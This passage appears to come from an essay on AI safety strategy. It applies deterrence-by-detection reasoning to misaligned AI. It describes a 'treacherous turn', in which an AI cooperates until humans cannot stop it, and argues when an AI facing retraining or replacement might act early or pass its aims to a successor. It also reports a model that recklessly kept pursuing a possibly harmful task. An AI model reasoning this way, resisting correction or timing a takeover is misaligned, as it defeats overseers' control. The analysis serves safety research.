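Warning systems can deter attackers who expect to be caught. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim argued this about military aggression in *Deterrence by Detection* (2020), a study for an American defence think tank. They proposed using drones to watch contested areas continuously, reasoning that governments are less likely to commit opportunistic aggression if they know others are watching and will publicise what they do.

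The argument needs a response as well as detection. Suppose an attacker gains G by succeeding and loses L by being stopped, compared with never trying. If q is the chance of being stopped, the attempt is worthwhile only when

(1 − q) × G > q × L

or when q is below G/(G + L). For an attacker who has as much to lose as to gain, the dividing line is 50 percent. In the four-step example, the defence stops 48 percent of projects with a 90-day response and 67 percent with a 30-day response, so the faster response would deter this attacker and the slower one would narrowly fail to. An attacker who values success nine times as much as they fear being stopped would go ahead unless the defence worked more than 90 percent of the time. Aum Shinrikyo attacked even though it expected a police raid within days, and partly because of it.

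The usual reply is that a patient opponent would wait. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people only once they can no longer stop it. Such an AI could let people build the robots and hand over the decisions, so it wouldn't need a secret factory. There would be nothing suspicious to detect until q had fallen close to zero.

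Waiting has risks for an AI too, because its developers may replace it. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that they retire it or retrain it in a way that removes its aims, those aims have only a 17 percent chance of lasting five years. An AI in that position might act early, while people could still catch it, which is one reason to hope that failed attempts would give some warning. Replacement no longer threatens the AI's aims if it can pass them on to its successor, as Agent-4 does in "AI 2027", so the training of new models needs especially close watching.

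When an opponent is deterred, the delay can also help the defenders by giving them more time to improve their monitoring and safety research, but people may come to depend more on AI during those years. Whether waiting favours the opponent depends on which of these changes happens faster, and people have some control over both.

Deterrence also assumes that the opponent weighs consequences, and the incidents of 2026 cast doubt on whether current AI does. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The threat of later punishment or shutdown may do little to restrain such a system, whereas a monitor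 that blocks the action doesn't depend on what the system expects.
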